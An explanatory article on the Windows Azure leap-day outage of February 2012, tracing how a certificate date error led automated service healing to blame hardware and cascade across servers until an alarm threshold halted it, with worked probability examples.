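# The Windows Azure leap-day outage of February 2012 and what it shows about automated repair that escalates to people

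## What was Windows Azure in 2012, and how did it repair itself?

Windows Azure was Microsoft's service for renting out computing power in its datacentres, and on 29 February 2012 it had a partial outage that took about 34 hours to clear. A date error in a small Microsoft program stopped newly created virtual machines from starting. The platform's repair software treated the failures as broken hardware and re-created the affected machines on other servers, where they failed again, until a built-in limit halted the repairs and triggered an alert to operators. Microsoft's engineers found the error, tested a fix on one group of servers, and then released it to most of the platform. In seven other groups, they installed an incompatible package on every server at once, which disconnected all the virtual machines there from the network, including those that had still been working.

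The main source for these events is Microsoft's post-mortem. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption on February 29, 2012* (2012) records that Bill Laing, corporate vice president for servers and cloud, promised a post-mortem within ten days and published it on the evening of Friday 9 March. It gives times to the minute, and in it Microsoft admits that its engineers hurried. But the people who ran the platform wrote it, and it leaves out details such as how many servers failed and how many customers lost service.

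### Rented virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software runs on it as if on a separate machine, but several virtual machines share one physical server. Microsoft put Windows Azure on general sale in 21 countries on 1 February 2010 (Microsoft, *Windows Azure General Availability*, 2010) and renamed it Microsoft Azure in April 2014 (Microsoft, *Upcoming Name Change for Windows Azure*, 2014).

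*Introducing Windows Azure* (Chappell, 2010), a white paper sponsored by Microsoft, describes how customers used the service. A developer uploaded an application with a configuration file stating how many copies of each part to run. Azure then created one virtual machine per copy and spread incoming requests across the machines. They came in five sizes, from a single slow processor core with 768 MB of memory to eight cores with 14 GB.

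Most of these virtual machines were designed to be disposable. Each one that ran an ordinary web or background program started from a standard operating-system image, so any extra software had to install itself again every time Azure created a new copy. Two requests from the same user might also reach different copies. Chappell therefore advised developers to keep anything important in Azure's separate storage service rather than inside a virtual machine. An application built this way loses little when one of its machines disappears, so Azure could replace a faulty machine by starting a new one elsewhere.

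### Clusters and their controllers

According to *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (Pandey, Chang and colleagues, 2018), Azure's servers sit in racks, each with its own power distribution unit and network switch. A group of racks forms a cluster, and the clusters in one building form a datacentre. In 2012 a cluster held about 1,000 servers.

Each cluster was run by a program called the Fabric Controller (FC). Chou (2012), in *Windows Azure and private cloud*, compares it to the kernel, the core program of an ordinary operating system, and lists four duties: allocating the datacentre's resources, preparing hardware for use, managing applications over their lifetime, and looking after their health. The FC ran as several copies in different racks, with one as the primary and another ready to take over. TechTarget's *How Azure actually works, courtesy of Mark Russinovich*,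 a summary of a 2010 talk by one of the platform's lead engineers, adds that applications already running would continue even if every copy failed.

Customers reached the Fabric Controller only indirectly. A developer who wanted more copies of an application requested them in a web portal, and a front-end system passed the request to the controller. Microsoft used the term "service management" for the functions that let customers deploy, update, stop and scale their applications. Running applications did not need service management, so Microsoft could switch it off without taking them down, but customers could not change their applications while it was off.

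Each cluster had its own Fabric Controller so that a malfunctioning controller could damage only that cluster. This worked in an unrelated failure ten months after the leap-day outage. According to Microsoft's *Details of the December 28th, 2012 Windows Azure Storage Disruption in US South*, a bug led one Fabric Controller to reformat the disks of about a tenth of the servers in a storage cluster. Staff had returned those servers from repair without turning on a protection against such reformatting. The accident made 1.8% of Azure's storage accounts unavailable for more than two days, but it did not reach a second cluster. Separate controllers offer much less protection against a defect in software that every cluster runs, because every cluster already has the defect.

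### Two agents and a heartbeat

Two small programs connected the Fabric Controller to the customer's virtual machines. The host agent (HA) ran on each physical server, outside the virtual machines, and carried out the controller's commands. The guest agent (GA) ran inside the virtual machine and was part of the operating-system image Microsoft supplied. Microsoft's security model treated the host agent as trusted but not the guest agent, which shared its virtual machine with the customer's code. Azure's storage clusters had no guest agents, so the leap-day error did not affect them.

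Every five seconds, the guest agent sent the host agent a heartbeat, a short message sent only to show that it was still running. If the heartbeats stopped, the platform waited ten minutes before acting. It gave a newly started guest agent 25 minutes to make first contact. These timings come from the slides for Russinovich's (2011) keynote, *Inside Windows Azure, Microsoft's Cloud OS*, which Microsoft (2016) later put online. In a later description of the repair system, Microsoft explains that the platform waited ten minutes because a virtual machine with a fully loaded processor can miss several health checks without anything being wrong with it.

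The same slides match each kind of failure to a response, and Chou's slides from August 2012 repeat the scheme unchanged.

| What fails | How the platform detects it | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the customer's application | The guest agent detects that the program has ended | Restarts the program |
| The virtual machine or its guest agent | The guest agent's heartbeats stop reaching the host agent | Restarts the virtual machine and the program in it |
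| The server's operating system or its host agent | The host agent's heartbeats stop reaching the Fabric Controller | Tries to recover the server and moves its virtual machines to others |
| The server's hardware | The host agent reports the fault to the Fabric Controller | Moves the virtual machines and marks the server "out for repair" |

Microsoft's *Heartbeats, Recovery, and the Load Balancer*, written by a support engineer, describes how the platform escalates its response when a restart does not help. If a host agent still does not respond, the Fabric Controller takes increasingly aggressive steps until it classifies the whole server as bad and starts the virtual machines on a new one. If a guest agent still does not respond, the platform restarts the virtual machine's operating system and may eventually try running the machine on a different server.

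The platform has little evidence to guide these repairs. A missing heartbeat shows only that a program is not communicating. Unless a component reports an error, the platform has to diagnose the cause from the remedies that have failed.

### The transfer certificate

Many applications need secrets, such as the private key for the security certificate that lets a web shop serve encrypted pages. Azure customers included these secrets in the application's package, and the Fabric Controller used the host agent to deliver them to the right virtual machine. Microsoft wanted the secrets encrypted in transit, even over the virtual network inside its own datacentres.

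The guest agent solved this by creating a transfer certificate, which comes with a pair of keys, when it started up. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The guest agent sent the public key to the host agent and kept the private key inside the virtual machine. The host agent then encrypted the application's secrets with the public key before sending them, so no other machine could read them on the way.

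Sending the public key was the first step in connecting the two agents, so a guest agent that could not create a certificate never made contact. A date error caused this failure on leap day.

A virtual machine that was already running kept the certificate it had. The post-mortem lists four occasions on which the guest agent had to make a new one:

- A customer launches a new deployment.
- A deployment scales out, which means that it adds virtual machines.
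- A deployment updates the operating system of its virtual machines.
- The Fabric Controller re-creates a virtual machine on another server because it has judged the old server unhealthy.

Launches, scaling and operating-system updates are routine, while re-creating a machine from an unhealthy server is a repair. The repair used the same start-up code as the routine operations. If that code broke, new machines would fail, and the platform would also lose its main way of replacing failed machines.

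### Service healing and Human Investigate

Microsoft calls this kind of repair "service healing." When a server fails, Azure automatically re-creates that server's virtual machines on other servers.

Suppose a disk in one server is wearing out. The host agent collects data on the hardware's health, and a growing number of bad sectors on a disk is a known warning sign. According to Microsoft's later description of the process, the platform may respond to the warning by moving the virtual machines before anything breaks. If the disk fails first and the server stops responding, the Fabric Controller reboots the server and waits for a set period. If the server does not come back healthy, the controller re-creates its virtual machines on healthy servers in the same part of the datacentre and redirects the application's traffic to them. So far, the customer's application has run with one copy fewer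 for a while, and nobody at Microsoft has had to intervene.

The Fabric Controller then puts the failed server in a state called Human Investigate (HI), which Pandey and colleagues define as the state of a server that the controller could not make operational again. The state does not specify what is wrong with the server, and the controller hands it to the datacentre's managers. Before putting a server in this state, the controller can try other repairs, which in the 2018 version of the system include turning the server's power off and on again.

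*Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes the human part of Azure's repair process a decade later. The server restarts into a diagnostic program, which opens a repair ticket if it finds a hardware fault. The ticket may identify the exact part, down to the slot of a memory module. A technician reseats a connector or swaps the part, and the server is tested again before it can host virtual machines. The median repair took three days, and the slowest 1% took 190 days or more. Customers don't have to wait for the repair, because their virtual machines have already moved to other servers.

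Such failures are routine in a datacentre. Lyu and colleagues calculate, from failure rates that they call optimistic, that faults in memory modules and solid-state drives alone will affect about a fifth of servers over six years, or roughly one server every eleven days in a cluster of 1,000. Servers in 2012 had different parts, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why Microsoft did not want to move virtual machines by hand after each failure.

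Service healing works in the disk case because the faulty disk stays in the old server and the new server has a different one. Moving a virtual machine doesn't help if the cause of the trouble moves with it or is already present on the new server.

### Update domains

Planned maintenance also took virtual machines down. Microsoft updated the operating system on its servers about once a month, and most updates required a reboot. Chappell notes that the Fabric Controller always worked on the assumption that a customer ran at least two copies of everything, so that it could shut one down without stopping the application. Microsoft promised 99.95% availability only to customers who ran at least two copies.

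The Fabric Controller sorted an application's copies into update domains to decide which could go down together. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Host Updates*, published after the outage, states that no planned update may take copies from different update domains offline at the same time. An application had five update domains by default and could ask for up to twenty. With ten copies in five domains, an update stops two copies at a time and the other eight keep working.

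When customers updated their own applications, the Fabric Controller normally waited for all the copies in one update domain to report healthy before it began the next. When Microsoft updated the underlying servers, the wait was limited. Each copy had five minutes to shut down and fifteen to report healthy after restarting. The update then continued regardless, so that one stuck virtual machine could not delay a whole datacentre.

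Azure used fault domains to protect against hardware failure, which update domains do not do. A fault domain was a group of servers, typically a rack, that a single hardware fault could take out together. Fultz (2012), in *Microsoft Azure Deployment Domains*, a magazine column from the month of the outage, gives the example of an application with three copies, each in its own update domain, but with two of them on the same rack. If that rack fails while an update has the third copy offline, the whole site is down.

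Microsoft applied the same rule to updates of its own host and guest agents. Because these updates kept to the update domains, each one normally took many hours to finish in a single cluster.

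## How did a date error lead the platform to blame its hardware?

The guest agent made each transfer certificate valid from midnight UTC at the start of the current day until the same date one year later. It calculated the end date by adding one to the year and leaving the day and month unchanged. On 29 February 2012, this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist. According to Microsoft's post-mortem, the guest agent then failed to create the certificate.

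The calculation could fail only on a leap day. From midnight UTC on 1 March, it gave a valid date, 1 March 2013, and it would have kept working until leap day 2016.

### The mistake in code

Microsoft described the calculation in words and did not publish the guest agent's source code, so outsiders do not know which programming language or functions it used. But the mistake is a common one. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year?* (2016), a warning to developers, shows it in C++:

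```cpp
SYSTEMTIME st;
GetSystemTime(&st);   // today's date, in UTC
st.wYear++;           // same day and month, next year
```

`SYSTEMTIME` is a Windows format that stores the year, month and day as separate numbers. The first line creates an empty date, the second fills in today's date, and the third adds one to the year. All three lines run without an error on leap day because Windows does not yet check whether the numbers form a real date.

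The result depends on which function receives the impossible date. Johnson-Pint (2020), in *It's 2020. Is your code ready for leap day?*, compares two Windows functions. `SystemTimeToFileTime` rejects 29 February 2021 and returns an error code, while `SystemTimeToVariantTime` treats it as 1 March 2021. Certificates need real dates, and Johnson-Pint lists the code that sets their validity as a common place for this bug to cause a failure. If the guest agent's code had rolled the date over to 1 March, its certificates would have lasted a day longer than intended, and probably nobody would have noticed.

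A correct version adds a check after the year has gone up:

```cpp
if (st.wMonth == 2 && st.wDay == 29)
    st.wDay = 28;     // the year after a leap year is never one
```

If the new date is 29 February, the code moves it back to 28 February. This is always right when a program adds one year, because two leap years never come in a row. A program that adds four years may land on a real 29 February, so it must also test whether the new year is a leap year. Microsoft's corrected version includes that test. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 will not be.

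Another fix is to add 365 days to 29 February 2012, which gives 28 February 2013. A certificate can easily tolerate being a day out. The built-in `AddYears` function in Microsoft's C# language also corrects the date automatically.

### Why nobody found it earlier

Most bugs appear within months of a release. *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug*, a post on Johnson-Pint's blog Code of Matt, explains why leap-year bugs stay hidden longer. The program passes its tests and works for years. Meanwhile, other teams build on it, its original developer may leave, and everyone comes to trust it because it has worked for so long. When 29 February arrives, several services can break at once.

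This was the first leap day on which paying customers depended on Azure. An ordinary test, which reads the computer's real clock, would miss this bug on 1,460 of every 1,461 days. Johnson-Pint recommends a "virtual clock" instead. The program gets the date from a replaceable component, and during a test the developer swaps in one that always returns 29 February.

Microsoft already had some warning. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year?* lists past failures in two of the company's own products in 2008, the previous leap year. A bug in its Exchange email software blocked most administrative work on 29 February, and its Zune music players stopped working on 31 December, the 366th day of the year.

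Searching existing code for such errors is slow. Before leap day 2020, as Johnson-Pint describes, a small team in Azure spent about nine months on the problem and scanned tens of thousands of source-code repositories across Microsoft. Many of the matches were harmless, such as code that adds one to the year of a date that always falls on the first of the month. The team therefore needed thousands of engineers to check the results for their own products.

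### One calendar for every region

Azure's guest agents took the date from UTC, so leap day began for all of them at midnight UTC, which was 4:00 PM on 28 February in Seattle and 8:00 AM on 29 February in Singapore. From then on, any guest agent that needed a new certificate failed, wherever its server was.

Separate datacentres and Fabric Controllers gave no protection because every region ran the same guest agent and entered leap day at the same time. SentinelOne's *The Azure Outage* calls the calendar a single point of failure, a part whose failure can bring down the whole system.

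The limits of remote copies were known long before cloud computing. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) studied 166 failures reported over seven months to Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. Gray estimated that keeping a copy of the data at a remote site protects against the 75% of failures that software did not cause, because the second site has different hardware, staff and surroundings. Both sites still run the same software. Gray expected a remote copy to guard against most software faults too, but only because most of them depend on a passing condition that the second site is unlikely to repeat. The leap-day error depended on the date, which was the same at every site.

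The regions entered leap day at the same time, but the damage appeared faster in some than in others. Running virtual machines kept their old certificates, so a cluster showed the error only after a new virtual machine was started there. *Windows Azure Service Disruption Update* (Laing, 2012), Microsoft's first statement on the outage, therefore refers to "a number of regions", and it already gives a leap-year error in a time calculation as the suspected cause.

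Staged deployment could not catch the error either. Releasing a program to a few servers first works well when a defect shows up soon after installation, but this one could have passed any number of careful releases between March 2008 and February 2012. By the time of the outage, it was on every server, in both the old and new versions of the guest agent.

SentinelOne considers two ways to stop all regions failing together and finds both weak. Running each datacentre on local time would spread midnight over several hours at best, and would probably cause more trouble than it prevented. A test cluster with its clock set a few days ahead would reach each date before the real service did, but would take a lot of work to maintain. Johnson-Pint reports that Microsoft looked into setting clocks forward and found it practical only for a single isolated machine. Login systems reject computers whose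 clocks disagree, and security certificates appear to have expired.

An engineer who set one isolated virtual machine's clock to 29 February and started it would probably have seen the failure, because the guest agent created its certificate before it contacted anything else.

### Three timeouts

The guest agent exited when it could not create its certificate. The host agent on the same server received no message, and it had no way to tell a guest agent that had already exited from one that was slow to start. Microsoft describes what it did next. For a virtual machine that first started at 4:00 PM, the sequence was:

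1. **4:00 PM.** The guest agent tries to create a certificate, fails and exits.
2. **4:25 PM.** The host agent has waited 25 minutes without contact. It resets the virtual machine's operating system to a fresh copy and restarts the machine. The new guest agent fails in the same way.
3. **4:50 PM.** A second 25 minutes have passed. The host agent resets and restarts the machine again.
4. **5:15 PM.** After the third timeout, the host agent reports to the Fabric Controller that the server is faulty. The Fabric Controller puts the server in Human Investigate and starts service healing.

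A restart clears a stuck program, and a fresh operating system replaces damaged files. Neither step could help here because the fresh copy contained the same guest agent and all three attempts fell on the same day in UTC.

There are good reasons to wait a long time before declaring a failure. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a Google study by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, found that most storage server failures lasted less than 15 minutes, according to Loughran's summary in *Reading* (2011). Loughran concludes that a monitoring system should not treat a failure as serious before then. A new virtual machine also has to load an operating system before its guest agent can run. If the host agent stopped waiting too early, it would keep restarting machines that only needed a few more minutes.

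Because of this long wait, a guest agent that fails in the first minute goes unnoticed for the next 24 minutes. The platform made three attempts in a row, so the first sign of trouble came 75 minutes after the first failure. Microsoft later promised to report such errors sooner.

### Why silence pointed to hardware

The three-timeout rule applied only to a clean virtual machine, one in which no customer code had yet run. Microsoft's post-mortem gives the reasoning in half a sentence: the cause had to be hardware, "since the GA would otherwise have reported an error." This is an argument by elimination. A new virtual machine can fail to make contact for four main reasons, and the rule appeared to rule out all but one:

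- **A passing fault**, such as a brief overload. Two retries would normally get past it.
- **The customer's code**, which runs beside the guest agent and can interfere with it. A clean machine has not run any.
- **A defect in Microsoft's own software.** The guest agent was supposed to report it.
- **Faulty hardware.** Nothing ruled this out, so the host agent reported it as the cause.

The third step was wrong because the guest agent could not contact the host agent until it had a certificate. It could report a software error that occurred after that point, but not one that occurred before. The assumption therefore held for many software faults, but not for those in the first moments of start-up, which look exactly like a dead machine.

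Gray had set a stricter standard for such programs in 1985. A program that detects a fault in itself should signal the failure and stop. Stopping prevents damage from bad data, and the signal lets the rest of the system respond at once. Azure's guest agent stopped, but the host agent got no signal.

The retries were better justified. Gray argued that most faults left in mature software disappear when the program restarts and tries again, because they depend on unusual timing or a temporary resource shortage. He called these faults Heisenbugs, and those that come back every time Bohrbugs. To estimate the share of each, he examined the error logs of Tandem's spooler program on several dozen systems. If one copy of the program failed, a partner copy took over and repeated the operation. The partner also failed in only one of 132 software faults.

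This is a small experiment on one program, and other software may contain many more repeatable faults. Gray's argument also assumes that months or years of production use expose the faults that happen on every attempt, and that developers then fix them. Azure had been on sale for two years, which is normally long enough to find such faults, but those years contained no leap day, so the guest agent's Bohrbug stayed as well hidden as a Heisenbug.

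When a Tandem process and its partner on a different processor both failed, Gray counted the cause as a permanent software bug. Azure's host agent instead reported broken hardware when a clean virtual machine failed three times on the same server. Gray had better grounds for his conclusion, because a defect in one processor would not easily explain failures on both. Either bad hardware or bad software would make all three of Azure's attempts fail.

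The host agent ran on the suspect server itself and still worked well enough to count timeouts and send a report. This was some further evidence that the server was healthy, but not proof, since a bad area of memory or disk can stop one program and spare another.

Some repair systems do not try to work out which program or part is at fault. Isard's 2007 paper *Autopilot* describes one, the software that ran the datacentres behind Microsoft's search engine. Autopilot treated the whole computer as the thing that fails and had only three remedies: reboot it, reinstall everything on it, or replace it. Its designers chose this so that the software would need no logic for finding the cause. If errors kept recurring on one computer, Autopilot moved to the next remedy and eventually marked the computer for replacement.

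Such a sequence works without a diagnosis as long as one of the remedies removes the cause. Replacing the server fixes bad hardware, and reinstalling the software fixes a damaged copy. None of the remedies fixes a defect in the software Microsoft supplies, because each reinstallation brings it back. Azure's sequence also had no remedy for such a defect. When all its remedies had failed, the platform sent the server to people as a hardware case.

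### What three failures on one server can show

A worked example shows how much the host agent could infer from its retries. All the probabilities in it are invented.

Suppose a clean virtual machine has just failed to start for the first time. Experience suggests a 90% chance that the cause is a passing fault, a 9% chance that it is bad hardware and a 1% chance that it is a permanent software defect. A passing fault has a 10% chance of recurring on each retry. Bad hardware and permanent software defects cause a failure every time.

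If two retries also fail, each starting probability has to be multiplied by the chance of two more failures:

- Passing fault: 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- Hardware: 0.09 × 1 × 1 = 0.09
- Software: 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01

These add up to 0.109, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the probabilities after only one retry, with figures rounded.

| Cause | After the first failure | After the second | After the third |
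|---|---|---|---|
| Passing fault | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| Hardware | 9% | 47% | 83% |
| Software | 1% | 5% | 9% |

The failed retries lowered the probability of a passing fault from 90% to 8% and raised the probability of a hardware fault to 83%. They did not help distinguish hardware from software, because either cause would make every retry fail. Hardware was nine times as likely as software before the retries and remained so after them. A hundred more failures on the same server would not change that ratio, or any other ratio the designers might have assumed at the start.

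Assuming that the guest agent reports all its own errors amounts to setting the probability of a software fault to zero. The probability of a hardware fault is then 91% after the third failure, which is a reasonable basis for taking a server out of service. The rule would therefore have worked well if the assumption had been true. On leap day the fault was in the software, so the assumption ruled out the correct explanation before the retries began.

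### What other servers could have added

The host agent diagnosed its server using evidence from that server alone. Evidence from the rest of the cluster can distinguish a hardware fault from a software defect, because hardware usually fails on one server at a time, while a defect in shared software affects every server that uses it.

A cluster of 1,000 servers with one hardware failure per 1,000 servers a day (another invented figure) would average 75 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.052, failures in any 75 minutes. If failures are independent, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events, gives a chance of about 94.9% of no failure in that time and about 4.9% of exactly one. The chance of two or more is 0.13%, or about 1 in 760.

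Suppose one server has failed three times, which by the earlier result makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of a hardware fault, and at least two other servers fail in the same 75 minutes. If hardware is to blame, the other failures are a coincidence with a chance of about 1 in 760. If the cause is a defect in software that all the servers share, and the others have also been starting new virtual machines, their failures are to be expected. The odds become 9 × 1/760 to 1, or about 84 to 1 in favour of software. Even with only one other failed server, which has a chance of about 1 in 20 if hardware is to blame, the odds would favour software by roughly 2 to 1.

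Real hardware seems to have been more reliable than the example assumes. *Characterizing Cloud Computing Hardware Reliability* (Vishwanath and Nagappan, 2010) examined repair records for more than 100,000 of Microsoft's servers over 14 months. About 8% of servers needed a hardware repair each year, or roughly 0.2 per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, the chance of two or more failures in 75 minutes falls to about 1 in 15,000. Even these records may overstate hardware faults, because they did not show whether each replacement had fixed the problem, and technicians may have replaced the wrong part when the failure was elsewhere.

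It is less safe to assume that failures are independent. According to Loughran's summary of the Google study, storage servers do not fail independently, and most simultaneous failures are within one rack. A broken switch or power unit can take out a whole rack, so several failures in the same rack are weak evidence of a software defect. Failures scattered across racks are much stronger evidence, and on leap day the error appeared in clusters that shared no racks. A power cut would also have stopped the host agents, but on leap day they were still running and sending reports.

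Rare coincidences also add up over time. A year contains about 7,000 periods of 75 minutes, so at the invented rate each cluster would have two or more hardware failures in the same period about nine times a year. A rule that flagged the software each time would often be wrong. The chance of three or more failures in the same period is only about 1 in 44,000, or once every six years in each cluster. A platform that compares its servers therefore still needs a threshold for how many failures to attribute to chance.

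In Isard's account of Autopilot, the programs that detected faults reported to a central program instead of carrying out repairs themselves. The central program could combine information from the whole cluster before it acted and limit how many computers were under repair at once. Azure's Fabric Controller also received reports from every server in its cluster, but by then the host agent had already made its diagnosis using evidence from only one server.

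Trying the virtual machine on a second server would have been a better test than a third attempt on the first. Even if one in a hundred spare servers had an undetected hardware fault, a failure there would have changed the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of a hardware fault to about 11 to 1 in favour of a fault in software or something else that had moved with the machine. Azure later started the virtual machines on other servers, but as a repair rather than as a test. When they failed there too, the host agents on those servers applied the same rule and reported more faulty hardware.

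## How did the repairs spread the fault, and what stopped them?

On leap day, putting a server in Human Investigate carried the fault to other servers. For a single server, the sequence was:

1. After the third timeout, the host agent reports faulty hardware, and the Fabric Controller puts the server in Human Investigate.
2. The Fabric Controller starts service healing. It re-creates every virtual machine assigned to that server on other servers, including those that were working normally.
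3. Each re-created virtual machine needs a new transfer certificate. Its guest agent cannot create one, because it is still 29 February in UTC.
4. No customer code has run in the re-created machine, so the three-timeout rule applies to it as well. After 75 minutes, the host agent on the new server reports faulty hardware, and the sequence begins again there.

The second step caused most of the damage. A virtual machine that had been running since before leap day already had a valid certificate and did not need a new one. It went down because another virtual machine on its server had failed to start. When the system tried to replace it, the replacement could not start either.

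Escalation normally means that the automation stops and a person takes over. The Fabric Controller did leave the server for datacentre staff, but escalation also triggered more automatic action for the virtual machines on it, without waiting for anyone to look at the server. On an ordinary day this is the right design, since customers should not have to wait for a technician. On leap day, handing one server to people started a new round of failures on several others.

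Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2016) class the outage in *Failure Recovery* as a case of "misidentified failure scope", because the platform treated a fault shared by every server as a fault in one server. They consider repairs that re-create a failed job elsewhere especially dangerous, because the job can take the fault with it. Their other example is a Facebook outage from September 2010, in which an automated system replaced invalid settings in a cache with fresh copies from a database. When the setting in the database was itself invalid, each repair fetched the same bad value, and the repeated requests overwhelmed the database.

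### A worked example

Microsoft did not publish how many servers failed or how many virtual machines each one ran, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers, each running seven virtual machines with room for one more. At 4:00 PM a customer launches a new virtual machine, which becomes the eighth on its server. The Fabric Controller puts each re-created machine on a different healthy server, with no limit on healing.

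Every server that fails then sends eight virtual machines to eight other servers, and each of those fails 75 minutes later.

| Time | Minutes since the start | Servers newly out of service | Total out of service | Virtual machines down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:15 PM | 75 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 6:30 PM | 150 | 8 | 9 | 64 |
| 7:45 PM | 225 | 64 | 73 | 512 |
| 9:00 PM | 300 | 512 | 585 | 4,096 |

After *n* rounds, the total number of failed servers is (8ⁿ − 1) ÷ 7. The fifth round would bring it to 4,681, but the cluster has only 415 servers left, so the last of them fail at 10:15 PM. In the first two and a half hours, the cluster loses only nine of its 1,000 servers, and very little seems to be wrong. The other 991 fail within the next four hours.

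The speed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the re-created machines landed two to a server, each failed server would bring down four others, and 85 servers instead of 585 would be out of service after 300 minutes. A server that held one large virtual machine would bring down only one other. A customer who launched ten machines on ten servers, however, would start ten chains at once. A real hardware failure on an ordinary server would start seven, because service healing would re-create all seven of its virtual machines elsewhere.

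The example also shows why the same repair had caused no such trouble before. The number of further servers that each failed server brings down, on average, is the number of virtual machines it sends out multiplied by the chance that each one fails for good. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 on a normal day, the result is 8 × 0.001 = 0.008, and the chain almost always ends with the first server. The chain grows only if the result is above 1, which here means that more than one in eight re-created machines must fail. On leap day all of them did. Microsoft would have learned very little from thousands of successful repairs about what would happen when every re-created machine failed.

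### What the threshold did

Microsoft had foreseen that a software bug might cascade in this way and had built in a limit. When the number of servers in Human Investigate reached the HI threshold, the Fabric Controller put the whole cluster into a similar state. According to Microsoft, the Fabric Controller then stopped service healing and all software updates that the platform itself had started. Critical alarms alerted the operations staff. Working virtual machines could keep running, but nothing would replace a machine that failed.

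Guo and colleagues omit this limit and describe a cascade that continued "ad infinitum until catastrophic failure occurred." In Microsoft's own account, which is the better source on this point, the threshold cut the cascade short.

Microsoft did not publish the threshold either. Suppose it was 50 servers in the example cluster. At 6:30 PM, nine servers are out of service and healing continues. At 7:45 PM, 64 more reports arrive almost at once, bringing the total to 73, and the Fabric Controller stops healing. The total overshoots the limit because the failures come in batches.

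Stopping at that point would protect the working virtual machines on the 64 newly reported servers, as well as the remaining servers. Those 64 servers still hold 448 working machines, seven on each, and healing would replace every one with a machine that cannot start. If the Fabric Controller leaves them where they are, 64 virtual machines are down at 7:45 PM rather than 512. The post-mortem does not record what happened to working machines on servers that entered Human Investigate after healing had stopped.

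In this example, the exact threshold makes no difference within each of two wide ranges. Any value from 10 to 73 stops the cascade at 7:45 PM with 73 servers lost, and any value from 74 to 585 stops it at 9:00 PM with 585 lost, 512 more.

The threshold stopped service healing and the platform's own updates, but customers could still start new virtual machines by launching applications or adding machines to existing ones. Those machines would fail too, and after 75 minutes their servers would also go into Human Investigate. Only the operators could prevent this, by switching off service management.

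### Why some clusters stopped at 5:15 PM

Microsoft was installing new versions of the Fabric Controller, the host agent and the guest agent on many clusters when leap day began. The update started new guest agents, which requested certificates, so the error appeared immediately in these clusters. The number of servers in Human Investigate reached the threshold at 5:15 PM, exactly three timeouts after midnight UTC.

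That timing suggests service healing had little to do with the first alarms. Healing began only after a server had timed out three times, so it could not have caused failures on other servers by 5:15 PM. The update had started enough virtual machines at about the same time to reach the threshold in the first round.

In clusters that were not being updated, the fault could start only when customers launched or scaled their services, or when a server was repaired after an ordinary hardware failure. It then had to spread from server to server in 75-minute rounds, as in the worked example. Microsoft confirms that it moved through these clusters more slowly.

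The updates harmed the clusters receiving them, but they also brought the alarm forward. In the example cluster, which has no update and a threshold of 50 failed servers, the first alarm would come at 7:45 PM, two and a half hours later than the real one. By then the fault could have been spreading slowly in every region, with no cluster having enough failed servers to alert anyone.

### How much the threshold saved

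SentinelOne, in an article first published on the software company Scalyr's blog, calls the threshold "an excellent defensive measure" and thinks the entire Azure platform might have gone down without it. That slightly overstates the risk, because the storage clusters had no guest agents. But every cluster that ran customers' applications was exposed, and the corrected guest agent was not ready until 11:20 PM. In the worked example, a cascade with no limit takes out the last server more than an hour earlier.

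Some direct evidence also fits a cascade that stopped early. By the time developers had identified the bug, at 6:38 PM, some applications had lost one or more virtual machines, but most applications with several machines were still available at reduced capacity. The slow start in the other clusters would also have helped. Nobody outside Microsoft can separate the two effects, because the company did not report how many clusters reached their thresholds.

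The threshold could not restore any virtual machines or diagnose the fault. The alarm alerted operators that many servers had failed, but the individual reports still listed hardware as the cause. Developers needed another 83 minutes to find the real cause.

The alarm threshold did not work across clusters either. Each Fabric Controller counted failures only among its own servers, so with a threshold of 50, ten clusters with 40 failed servers each would have 400 failures and raise no alarm. A cluster below its threshold went on healing even after the same fault had made others stop. Using separate controllers kept a malfunction in one from damaging the rest, but it also meant that a warning in one could reach the rest only through the operators.

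Stopping the updates left seven clusters with a mixture of old and new agents, which complicated their repair later that night.

### Too low or too high

A threshold that is too low turns off healing when customers need it, most clearly when a whole rack fails. A typical application rack in Isard's description of Autopilot held 20 computers. If the rack's power unit fails, all 20 servers stop at once because of a real hardware fault, and the right response is to move their virtual machines to other racks. With a threshold of 15, the Fabric Controller would stop healing and wait for an operator even though healthy servers were available.

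The threshold also has to allow for servers already waiting for repair, because it counts every server in Human Investigate, not just recent arrivals. This backlog should be small. Vishwanath and Nagappan found about 0.2 hardware repairs a day per 1,000 servers, and Lyu and colleagues found a median repair time of three days. At those rates, a cluster would usually have no more than one or two servers waiting. The few repairs that take months add slightly to this. If staff fell far behind, though, the backlog could bring a healthy cluster close to its limit.

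A threshold that is too high allows another round of failures, and each round in the example is eight times as large as the one before. For that cluster, a threshold between about 30 and 73 would be reasonable, because it would leave room for a failed rack and a backlog but still stop the cascade after the third round. Real operators have a harder choice because they do not know how fast the next cascade will grow.

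### Limiting the rate of repairs

SentinelOne draws a general rule from the threshold, "rate limit dangerous actions." Marking a server as bad reduces the cluster's capacity and disrupts every virtual machine on that server, even though it looks like harmless bookkeeping. Some bad servers are normal, but if many go bad together, something deeper is probably wrong, and the software should do nothing and alert a person. The article applies the same rule to deleting data, because its author had seen a bug in a large service rapidly delete database records. By the time anyone noticed, the damage was severe, and the team recovered the data with great effort and some luck. A cap on deletions per hour, or just an alert, would have exposed the bug much sooner.

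The HI threshold limited a total, not a rate, so below it the Fabric Controller could heal any number of servers at once. Autopilot did limit the rate, by capping the number of simultaneous repairs. Isard says this cap was meant to stop a faulty monitoring program from rebooting an entire cluster at once.

Such a limit slows a cascade. Suppose the Fabric Controller in the worked example heals one server at a time and waits for the result before healing the next. Each round then adds eight failed servers, instead of eight times as many as the round before. The total goes from 1 to 9, 17 and then 25 failed servers after 300 minutes, instead of 585.

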